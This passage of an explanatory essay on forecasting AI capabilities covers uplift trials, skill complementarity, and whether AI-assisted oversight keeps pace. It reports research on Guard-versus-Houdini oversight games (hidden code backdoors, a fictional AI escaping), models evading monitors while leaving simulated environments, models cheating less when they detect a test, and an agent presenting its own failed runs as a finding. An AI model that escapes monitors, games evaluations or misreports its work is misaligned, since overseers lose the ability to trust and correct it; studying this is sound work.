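where each B is a model's score on one benchmark and each β is the effect of that score on uplift. Developers would run another human trial only as a spot check, or when the predicted uplift passed a threshold. Each danger would have its own benchmarks. Biological uplift might depend on biology exams and on how reliably the model follows instructions, and cyber uplift on programming and exploit-writing.

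This is a sensible idea, but there isn't enough data to fit the equation yet. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful uplift, only one of which is about cybersecurity. Two early studies of biological threats found ratios of 0.94 and 1.15, neither of them statistically significant. Anthropic has tested several models on the same task in two cases:

| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
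|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | Not tested |
| Reconstructing a virus | 1.32 | Not tested | 1.82 | 1.97 |

The ratios rise with newer and stronger models, as we would expect from general progress, but their sizes are much less certain. On the planning task, only the result for Opus 4 was statistically significant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 1.5, but Anthropic measured 2.1 for the same model in an earlier trial on that kind of task. That difference is more than half the gap between the weakest and strongest models in the table.

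Each task has results for only three models. A regression with one benchmark and a constant has two numbers to estimate, which leaves only one result to check the fit. With two benchmarks, it can usually fit all three results exactly, even if the benchmarks are unrelated to uplift. More trials would help, but benchmark scores tend to rise together, so it would still be hard to tell which skill was responsible. The regression might predict well for ordinary models but fail for one whose developer had filtered biology out of the training data.

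Using a ratio also causes problems. If the highest possible score is 100% and people without AI score 40%, U can't exceed 2.5 however good the model is. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety trial should be able to detect, but on such a scale U can reach 5 only if people without AI score 20% or less. If they score zero and people with AI don't, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues reasonably treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new capability, but the regression can't include infinite values, so it would have to leave out the most worrying cases.

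The trials also differ from the real danger, because researchers can't ethically ask people to make a weapon and instead use safer tasks that resemble parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether performance on one such task predicts performance on similar ones, and suggest requiring it to explain more than 25% of the variance. But in their appendix they recommend a much weaker standard, a correlation of 0.25 between the uplift on the two tasks, which explains only about 6% of the variance. At that level, even an accurate prediction of the trial's result would be of very little help in predicting the danger.

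### Why dates are harder than directions

To turn general progress into a date, a forecaster needs to know how capable a model must be before the dangerous capability appears. If that level is K on a general scale, the best current model is at C and progress is v points a year, then

years until arrival = (K − C) ÷ v

A forecaster can predict the direction knowing only that v is positive and that the dangerous capability rises with general capability. Predicting the date requires good values for both K and v. If v is 14 points a year, a seven-point error in K moves the predicted date by six months. In cybersecurity, tests have shown roughly which models can do what, so much of the uncertainty is about the speed of progress and the size of the next jump. For biological weapons, nobody has a good estimate of K.

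K also depends on how strictly people define the capability. OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to succeed against hardened systems, and OpenAI put Astra at that level. Irregular found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but couldn't successfully attack fully hardened ones. AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's rating. Forecasters who agreed about Astra's scores could still disagree about whether the date had already passed.

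Capabilities also rise in steps, as new models arrive. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level, and its successor reached Critical. OpenAI would have crossed the Critical threshold with the same model on the same day wherever the threshold lay between those two models. When jumps are this large, a forecaster can gain more from knowing when the next model will be ready than from estimating the threshold more exactly.

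For misuse, the important date may be when a model with the capability becomes available for anyone to download, because users can then remove the model's safeguards. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open model at the time of testing, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, which put it four months behind the leading closed models. On the longer cyber ranges, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which put it seven months behind.

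## When does a result need several capabilities at once?

Most benchmarks test one kind of skill, but automating a job or carrying out an attack usually takes several. To predict either from benchmark scores, a forecaster has to decide whether a strong skill can make up for a weak one.

### Sums, products and minimums

Suppose that a result depends on n skills, and that a system's levels at them are q₁ to qₙ, each between 0 and 1. Three simple models combine them in different ways:

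weighted sum: V = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

product: V = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

minimum: V = the smallest of q₁, q₂, …, qₙ

In a weighted sum, where the weights w add up to 1, skills are substitutes. A student who is bad at geometry can still pass a maths exam by doing well in algebra. In a product, every skill is required, because a zero in any of them makes the result zero. In a minimum, the weakest skill is a strict bottleneck, like the slowest machine on an assembly line. Improving any other skill doesn't change the result.

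| Levels at three skills | Equally weighted sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 70% | 34% | 70% |
| 95%, 95%, 20% | 70% | 18% | 20% |
| The same, with a strong skill raised to 100% | 72% | 19% | 20% |
| The same, with the weak skill raised to 25% instead | 72% | 23% | 25% |

A forecaster who saw only the average would think these systems were nearly the same. The four-ability version of the ECI can also hide differences between systems, because it adds abilities together.

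Skills are complements in the product model, because the gain from a small improvement in one skill is proportional to the product of all the others. Economists know the model from Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), which is named after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer defines a worker's skill, q, as the average share of a product's full value that remains after the worker does one task. Expected output is proportional to the product of all the workers' qs. He assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that a firm can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. Small differences in skill then produce large differences in output, and firms whose other workers are already good gain the most from hiring another good one.

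Recent work on AI and economic growth uses a more general formula. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine the output of many tasks as

Y = (α₁Y₁^ρ + α₂Y₂^ρ + … + αₙYₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

where each α is a task's importance and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. If the importances add up to 1, the formula approaches a weighted sum as σ becomes very large, a weighted version of the product as σ approaches 1, and the minimum as σ approaches zero. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1. Every task is then a "weak link", and total output stays finite even if machines produce an infinite amount of everything else.

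For example, take ten equally important tasks and σ = 0.5. If AI makes five of them infinitely productive and nothing else changes, total output only doubles. If the people who did those five tasks move to the other five, output quadruples instead. Weak links therefore hold growth back less when people can move to the tasks that AI can't do.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because its author expects automation sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each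 other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Historical evidence is unlikely to settle that disagreement. Jones and Tonetti used an AI research tool to estimate which tasks businesses automated each year, an exercise they call a "heroic measurement", and even a perfect record of the past wouldn't show how soon AI will automate the remaining tasks.

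### Five required steps

Suppose a task has five required steps, and success at one step tells us nothing about success at the others.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% at all five | 3% |
| 90% at all five | 59% |
| 90% at four, 10% at the fifth | 7% |
| 100% at four, 10% at the fifth | 10% |

If a task has five independent steps that must all succeed, raising each step's success rate from 50% to 90% makes the whole task about 19 times as likely to succeed. But if one step stays at 10%, raising the other four from 90% to 100% increases the whole task's success rate only from 7% to 10%.

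In practice the steps are rarely independent, because they draw on the same skills and some tasks are easier than others. Suppose a model succeeds at each of five steps 80% of the time on half of its tasks and 20% of the time on the other half. Its average at each step is still 50%, but it completes 16% of the tasks instead of the 3% we would get by multiplying the five averages, which assumes complete independence. The chance of completing a task can never exceed the chance of passing its hardest step. It reaches that limit when the steps are completely dependent, meaning that the model passes every other step whenever it passes the hardest one.

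Real tests show both effects. OSWorld 2.0 gives AI agents computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of them but earned 54.8% with partial credit. If every task had five independent steps and the model passed each one 54.8% of the time, it would complete only 5% of the tasks. At that pass rate, tasks would need fewer than three independent steps to produce the actual 20.6%. This suggests that a model that gets one part of a task right is more likely to get the rest right, although partial credit is only a rough measure of success at each step.

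Retries can also greatly increase a model's chance of success. A model with a 50% chance of success at each of five steps has a 9% chance of finishing the whole task at least once in three independent attempts. If it can instead check each step and try it up to three times before moving on, its chance is 51%. An agent that notices its own mistakes can therefore do much better on long tasks without getting any better at the individual steps.

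An unnoticed mistake can spoil all the work that follows it. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. On average, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees' work, but Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task. Hong and colleagues removed one kind of task, making a basic chart, from the test because AI had already become good enough at it for Epoch to automate part of it.

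Firms may also automate in jumps. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that when output depends on the product of task qualities, automating one task changes the return to automating the others. A firm may then do best by automating several tasks together, even if AI quality improves smoothly. A forecaster who assumed that adoption would follow average benchmark scores would probably expect too much automation at first, and then be surprised by how quickly it happened.

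### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index (RLI) to test whether benchmark gains turn into economic value. It has 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and realistic pictures of it in two kinds of gold. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the main score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. There is no partial credit, so a beautiful ring with the wrong stone should count as a failure.

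The best agent managed 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, about twice as many as GPT-6 Astra. But the two models are only five points apart on the ECI, at 174 and 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the models' scores on the RLI and several other tests:

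| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% |
| Simulated robotics | 64.9% | 39.4% | 29.8% |
| Knowledge work (AA-Briefcase) | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% |
| Computer use, with partial credit | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% |
| Software engineering (FrontierSWE) | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% |
| Reading charts | 73.4% | 64.4% | 71.0% |

The gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra on RLI is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The gap is over 20 points, and with 240 projects each, the margin of error is about 8 points.

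Complementarity could easily produce a gap this large, because a moderate lead at each step can roughly double the number of projects finished. If every project had five independent steps of equal difficulty, Astra would need to succeed at each step 73% of the time to complete 20.8% of the projects, and Fable 5.2 would need 84% to complete 41.3%. With ten steps, the figures would be 85% and 92%.

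However, the ECI's formula can produce the same gap without complementarity. This requires a slope of about 0.2, close to the 0.21 that Epoch found for ARC-AGI. In the five-step version, each step needs a slope of only about 0.13, because requiring several steps makes the curve for the whole project steeper. Both slopes are within the range of ordinary benchmarks, so we can't tell from the RLI scores which explanation is right.

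The models' different strengths may also explain the results. Astra's overall score owes a lot to maths, which freelance work such as animation rarely needs at an advanced level. On an earlier version of the index, Astra scored 170 in maths but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Anthropic calls Fable 5.2 its best model for 3D design, hardware and motion, which are common in RLI projects. The robotics result may reflect the same spatial skill, although Anthropic ran that test itself. Computer use is a less likely explanation, because Opus 5.5 was only two points behind Fable 5.2 on the computer-use test but completed half as many projects.

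A new spatial skill might be an example of complementarity. If earlier AI systems could already read a client's instructions and write the necessary code, but couldn't judge whether a 3D model looked right, then fixing that one weakness would let them finish many more projects. The RLI gives this some support. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but according to 新智元, this pattern did not hold on the RLI. Long projects would be clearly harder if every hour of work added another step that could fail, whereas a missing skill can ruin a short project as easily as a long one.

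Effort could also account for part of the gap. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, on another set of tests, Fable 5.2 produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model and took an average of 45 minutes per task. Spending matters on the RLI because the July version let agents revise their work after a second AI agent reviewed it like a demanding client, according to The Decoder. In that round, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other models only $50, because Fable 5's tokens cost more. Anthropic's table lists Fable 5.2 as running at high effort but gives no budget for any model. If Fable 5.2 had more chances to revise its work, the comparison exaggerates its advantage in skill.

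The most likely explanation is that the models differed in some combination of spatial skill and effort, and complementarity turned this into a much larger difference in finished work. To test this, researchers could give the models equal budgets and score each project requirement separately. Complementarity would be a good explanation if Astra's rejected projects usually failed on only one requirement. If they failed on most, the more likely explanation would be that Fable 5.2 is much better at this kind of work.

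None of the six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), not even Fable 5.2, met Epoch's standard for its own employees' work. A model's success at one set of complete projects doesn't reliably predict its success at another set where different weaknesses limit the model.

### Steps towards harm

The same reasoning applies to dangerous capabilities. In *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, proposes watching for the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something seriously harmful. It calls them "but for" skills because the harmful action would be impossible without them. It wants developers to report each one to government AI safety institutes as soon as they find it, and to introduce safeguards when these skills appear, long before a model reaches a threshold for catastrophic risk.

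This gives earlier warning than a single threshold, but the number of skills a model has is a poor measure of how close it is to performing the action. If an action requires five skills and a model has four, a weighted sum would put the model at 80%, while the product would still be zero. The fifth skill might arrive with the next model or take ten years. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate when the slowest skill will arrive, and a list of the skills models already have doesn't provide that date.

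A risk model built from attack steps turns such a list into an estimate of harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that every step succeeds × harm per success

AI can raise any of these by making attempts cheaper, so that more people try, or by helping with individual steps. The modeller has to estimate each step's chance of success assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

Suppose each of five steps has a 50% chance of success without AI, and AI raises four of them to 90% but can't help with the fifth, which might be physical work. The overall chance of success rises from 3% to 33%, about tenfold. If the fifth step has only a 10% chance, the overall chance rises from 0.6% to 7%, again about tenfold. In the product model, then, a physical bottleneck lowers the absolute risk but not the relative increase from AI. In the strict bottleneck model, AI would make no difference in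 the second case, because the hardest step would still limit the overall chance to 10%.

The right model depends on who is attempting the attack. AI adds nothing if everyone who can do the physical work already has the knowledge for the other steps, but it could add a lot if many people have the practical skill and lack the knowledge. Uplift trials could help distinguish these cases by recording which step each participant failed at, and whether participants who were good at practical work were held back by a lack of knowledge.

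Complementarity also affects which attackers gain most. Suppose an attack has five steps, and AI raises the chance of success at one of them from 50% to 90%. The chance of completing all five rises by 2.5 percentage points for a group with a 50% chance at each of the other steps, and by 26 points for a group with a 90% chance at each. The largest absolute increase per attempt may therefore go to organizations that are already competent. Uplift studies often recruit novices instead, because there are many more of them and a new ability to cause harm would be most obvious in that group.

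### Can someone else supply the missing step?

A skill can be essential for a model working alone but not for a person using that model. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at each of four steps and 10% of the time at a fifth will complete all five about 7% of the time. If an attacker finds someone who can do the fifth step 80% of the time, the success rate rises to about 52%. The helper could also be a software tool, a commercial service or another AI model. Anyone who says that a model is safe because it lacks a required skill is also assuming that its users can't get that skill elsewhere.

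This is a strong reply to bottlenecks that money can remove, but a weaker one to others. Recruiting people takes time and makes a secret harder to keep, and some practical skills take years to learn. Something can also go wrong each time work passes between a person and AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), which applies the O-ring model to ordinary jobs, the gains from automation depend on both the number of tasks AI can do and their order. If AI can do four steps in a row, a person has to take over only once, but if the person's step comes in the middle, the work changes hands twice.

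*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link of a chain can do great damage. AI has to take over nearly all the weak links to transform the economy, but someone who wants to cause serious harm might need only an AI that is extremely good at software engineering, which they could use to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Such an attack still has several steps, but far fewer than the work of an entire economy. This is a good reason to think some dangerous capabilities will arrive before the largest economic effects, though it doesn't show how long before.

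Defenders can use complementarity too. In the product model, halving the chance of success at any required step halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds, so defenders can choose whichever step is easiest to block. This works much less well if attackers have another way to complete the step. With two independent methods that each succeed half the time, the step has a 75% chance of success, and blocking one method completely only lowers it to 50%. As AI improves, it may give attackers new ways around steps that used to be essential, so developers would have to keep checking whether each "but for" skill on their lists is still essential.

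## Does AI help with oversight grow as fast as the need for it?

To catch a subtle bug, a reviewer has to work out what a program is meant to do, follow the code, and think of inputs that would break it. A programmer needs much the same skills to avoid writing the bug. Models should therefore get better at helping with oversight as they improve in general, even if developers do nothing special about it. But better models also produce more work, and work that is harder to check, so the need for oversight grows too. A high correlation between the help and the need doesn't show which grows faster, because both can rise while the gap between them widens.

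The need for oversight grows with the amount of work AI does, even if the work gets no harder. Suppose that one in 1,000 pieces of AI-written code contains sabotage, and that an AI reviewer catches 90% of the sabotage but also flags 5% of the harmless code. The reviewer would raise about 51 alarms for every 1,000 pieces, and only about one of them would be real. If AI writes ten times as much code, people have to look into ten times as many false alarms unless the reviewer improves.

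### Oversight tests that track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. The title is their word for presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They scored the general capability of 26 chat models using the first principal component of the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance. They then calculated the rank correlation between these capability scores and the models' results on each safety benchmark, with the sign set so that higher results always meant safer.

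| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so QuALITY and GPQA look like two more capability benchmarks. They count as safety benchmarks because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, in which people or weaker AI systems supervise a system that is better at the task. But Ren and colleagues measured how well each model answered the questions by itself, whereas an oversight experiment measures how often a weaker judge reaches the right answer with a stronger model's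 help. The high correlations therefore show that the ability to answer such questions, which is one part of oversight, rises with general capability. That is good news, but it doesn't show that oversight improves as fast as the systems it has to check.

Other qualities that a good reviewer needs don't improve as readily with capability. A sycophantic reviewer may approve bad work because the user seems to like it, and in this sample the more capable models were more sycophantic. A reviewer should also know when it might be wrong. Ren and colleagues found that the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. The Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5%, but that is because it also depends on how often the model is right.

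Studies of later models also find that safety benchmarks don't all measure the same thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three separate abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, while three explained 77%. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.22 between agent-safety benchmarks across 18 models. Generally more capable models tended to be better at recognizing safe records of AI agents' actions as safe, but worse at refusing harmful tasks. This pattern resembles the split between knowledge and propensity in Ren's results, but it is weak support for that split because it disappeared when the researchers left out Meta's models.

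The detection results are more of a problem for anyone who expects oversight to improve automatically. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks labelled "safety detection" often had correlations near or below zero with one another. If spotting unsafe material were a single skill that came with general capability, those benchmarks should rank models in roughly the same order.

### Scoring the overseer and the overseen

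To compare the two rates of growth directly, researchers have to measure the overseer and the system it oversees on the same scale. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this by having models play games against each other. One model, the Guard, tries to catch or stop the other, the Houdini. Each model gets two Elo ratings, like those of chess players, one for its skill as a Guard (G) and one for its skill as a Houdini (H). In a game between two models,

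chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once there was nothing left to learn. Models followed this pattern in a simple counting game, though some weaker ones deviated from it. The researchers then fitted lines for four games that are more like oversight. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the Guard's.

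| Game | The Guard's job | How skill changes with general capability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Both improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard improves, Houdini stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Houdini improves much faster | 10.0% |
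| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Guard improves, Houdini stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is far above the others but barely better than guessing, because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time.

In three of the four games, Guards gained more from general capability than Houdinis did, and oversight still usually failed at this gap. The reason is that a Guard's chances depend on how far behind it is as well as on how fast it improves. If x is the Houdini's general rating and the Guard trails by a fixed lag, then on the straight part of the lines

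G − H = (a − b) + (m_G − m_H) × x − m_G × lag

where a and b are the starting levels of the two skills, and m_G and m_H are the points of skill that a Guard and a Houdini gain for each point of general capability. The next table takes an invented game in which the starting levels are equal, and keeps the Guard 400 points behind as both models improve.

| Skill gained per general point | Guard wins at the start | After 400 points of progress | After 800 points |
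|---|---|---|---|
| Guard 1, Houdini 0.5 | 9% | 24% | 50% |
| Guard 1, Houdini 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Guard 0.5, Houdini 1 | 24% | 9% | 3% |

The Guard's skill and the Houdini's are perfectly correlated in every row, yet oversight improves in one row, stays the same in another and worsens in the third. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the slopes and the lag as well as the correlation.

Engels and colleagues also studied whether a chain of smaller steps could bridge a large capability gap. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose that both skills rise one for one with general capability, and that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general capability. Overseeing a Houdini 400 points stronger in one step then works 50% of the time. Two steps of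 200 points each work 76% of the time, or 58% together, while four steps of 100 points work 52% of the time together. Without the initial advantage, a chain is less likely to succeed than a single step, with one step working 9% of the time and two steps 6%.

The success rates in the table of games are already calculated for the best number of steps, and on the assumption that the steps are independent. That assumption is doubtful, since a flaw that the first overseer misses could affect every model after it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could reduce the errors or make them worse.

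The games differ greatly from real oversight. In Wargames, another language model narrates the story and decides whether the AI has escaped, so a model that does well as Houdini may only be good at writing plausible plans. The researchers told the models to be deceptive rather than testing models that had learned to deceive. In Backdoor Code, the programs only had to pass automated tests, and the backdoor would often have been obvious to a person.

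Backdoor Code is also less alarming than its slopes suggest. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no better at fooling the Guard, so the steep slope comes mostly from ordinary programming skill. Current models rarely fail to write a working program of that size, so further improvement in programming probably won't help Houdini much more. Later models might or might not hide their backdoors better. The low percentages shouldn't be treated as forecasts, but the games are good evidence that the balance between overseer and overseen differs a lot from task to task.

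### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A company could remove the lag by having its strongest model review the work of an identical copy. The reviewer would be as capable as the copy, but it would tend to miss the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

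similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of four-choice questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they will choose the same answer about 81% of the time. If they instead agree 90% of the time, their similarity is about 0.46, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. CAPA also uses the probability that a model gives each answer, when available, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

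Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to exam questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The researchers also sorted 130 models into five accuracy bands and compared models from different developers within each band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes.

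More similar mistakes can cancel out the benefit of a more skilled reviewer. If the author is wrong with probability w, the reviewer with probability c, and the correlation between their errors is r, then

chance that both are wrong = wc + r√(w(1 − w)c(1 − c))

The table assumes that a reviewer catches a mistake only when it would have got the answer right itself.

| Error rate of each model | Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Share of the author's mistakes that get through |
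|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 5.6% | 28% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 10% | 0.56 | 6.0% | 60% |

Going from the top row to the bottom, both models make half as many mistakes, and yet slightly more mistakes get past the reviewer.

The figure of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but they made the same mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of judges,

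effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With n = 3 and r = 0.56, the three judges are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more judges like them would help little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, or about 1.8. Ten judges built from five small open models had a lower average correlation, 0.21, and were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors more independent, but it doesn't always make their majority vote more accurate. The errors of frontier judges and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. A group of six frontier judges and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies. On a second dataset, built for safety training, those three judges averaged 71% accuracy individually and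 their majority vote was right 68% of the time, so voting may not have helped there.

Several other studies have found that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, found that errors were about as correlated between developers as within one, so using another developer's model as a reviewer may not add much protection. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge, and using each company's more advanced version didn't remove them.

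Some of these shared errors may be correct answers that were marked wrong because the reference answer was wrong. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong and two judges make independent mistakes on 3% of the pairs. Each judge will appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.59, because both will usually be marked wrong when the reference is wrong. Those numbers are close to the ones for the frontier judges. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the reference answers, and this hardly changed the correlation among the small judges. But the small judges were already wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad references made little difference. Bad references could also explain part of the trend that Goel and colleagues found, because better models would be more likely to agree on the true answer.

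Experts could find out how much of the correlation is real by rechecking the cases where all the best models disagree with the reference answer. Until somebody does, the evidence that models share errors is much stronger than the evidence that shared errors grow as fast as the raw correlations imply. Even a modest correlation makes a second AI opinion less useful than it seems.

### Models that recognize tests

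Before people rely on a model, whether as a worker or as a reviewer, they test how it behaves. Those tests are less informative if the model can tell that it is in one and changes its behaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that help people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site ifeng gives figures from AISI's tests:

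- In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.
- GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working. Earlier models managed only six-minute problems. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning has less to go on when the model can do more without writing.
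- When models tried to leave a weakly protected simulated environment, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, against less than 15% for earlier models.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it is about 16% of all runs. The version AISI tested also lacked the model's usual safeguards. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

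A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic measures how often models do act on it by using their internal activity to look for cases where treating the situation as a test affected a real choice. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that such cases made up 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, but that Anthropic published little about whether the choices got better or worse.

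Other experiments have measured the effect on behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating, and sometimes added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. An obvious test would therefore badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats elsewhere. However, peralice did the work in a couple of days and chose that line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests.

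OpenAI's models had the opposite problem. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made it do much better if the description was right and much worse if it was wrong. These results may be compatible with peralice's, because peralice's added line told the model what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark.

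A model that can recognize tests may look safer or less safe than it is. This weakens oversight even if it never makes models behave worse, because people are less able to tell which models to trust. It also makes the propensities in a joint forecast harder to estimate just as the capabilities become more important.

### Where checking is easier than producing

Solving a sudoku takes much longer than checking the solution. If AI work is usually like this, a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system, even as the need for oversight grows.

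Some of the most important AI work can be checked without relying on a second model's judgement, which might contain the same errors as the first's. A working exploit shows that a flaw in a program is real, and a program can check every line of a formal proof. But somebody still has to make sure that the proof is of the right theorem and that a program's tests cover what matters. If the same AI wrote both the program and its tests, it may have overlooked the same case in each.

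Reliable checks can also make an unreliable model useful. A model that solves a problem in 20% of its attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time. A perfect check lets people pick out a correct attempt whenever there is one, so they end up with a correct solution 89% of the time, compared with 20% if they have no way to tell which attempt worked.

Models often can't check their own work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a study in which ten leading agents didn't reliably do better with more attempts, partly because they couldn't identify which attempt had succeeded. The survey also reports that outside checks helped on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips under many constraints. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, and stronger reasoning models about 10%. Reasoning models combined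 with formal verifiers and critics reached about 65% in the best case. Travel plans suit this approach because their budgets, dates and bookings can all be written as rules.

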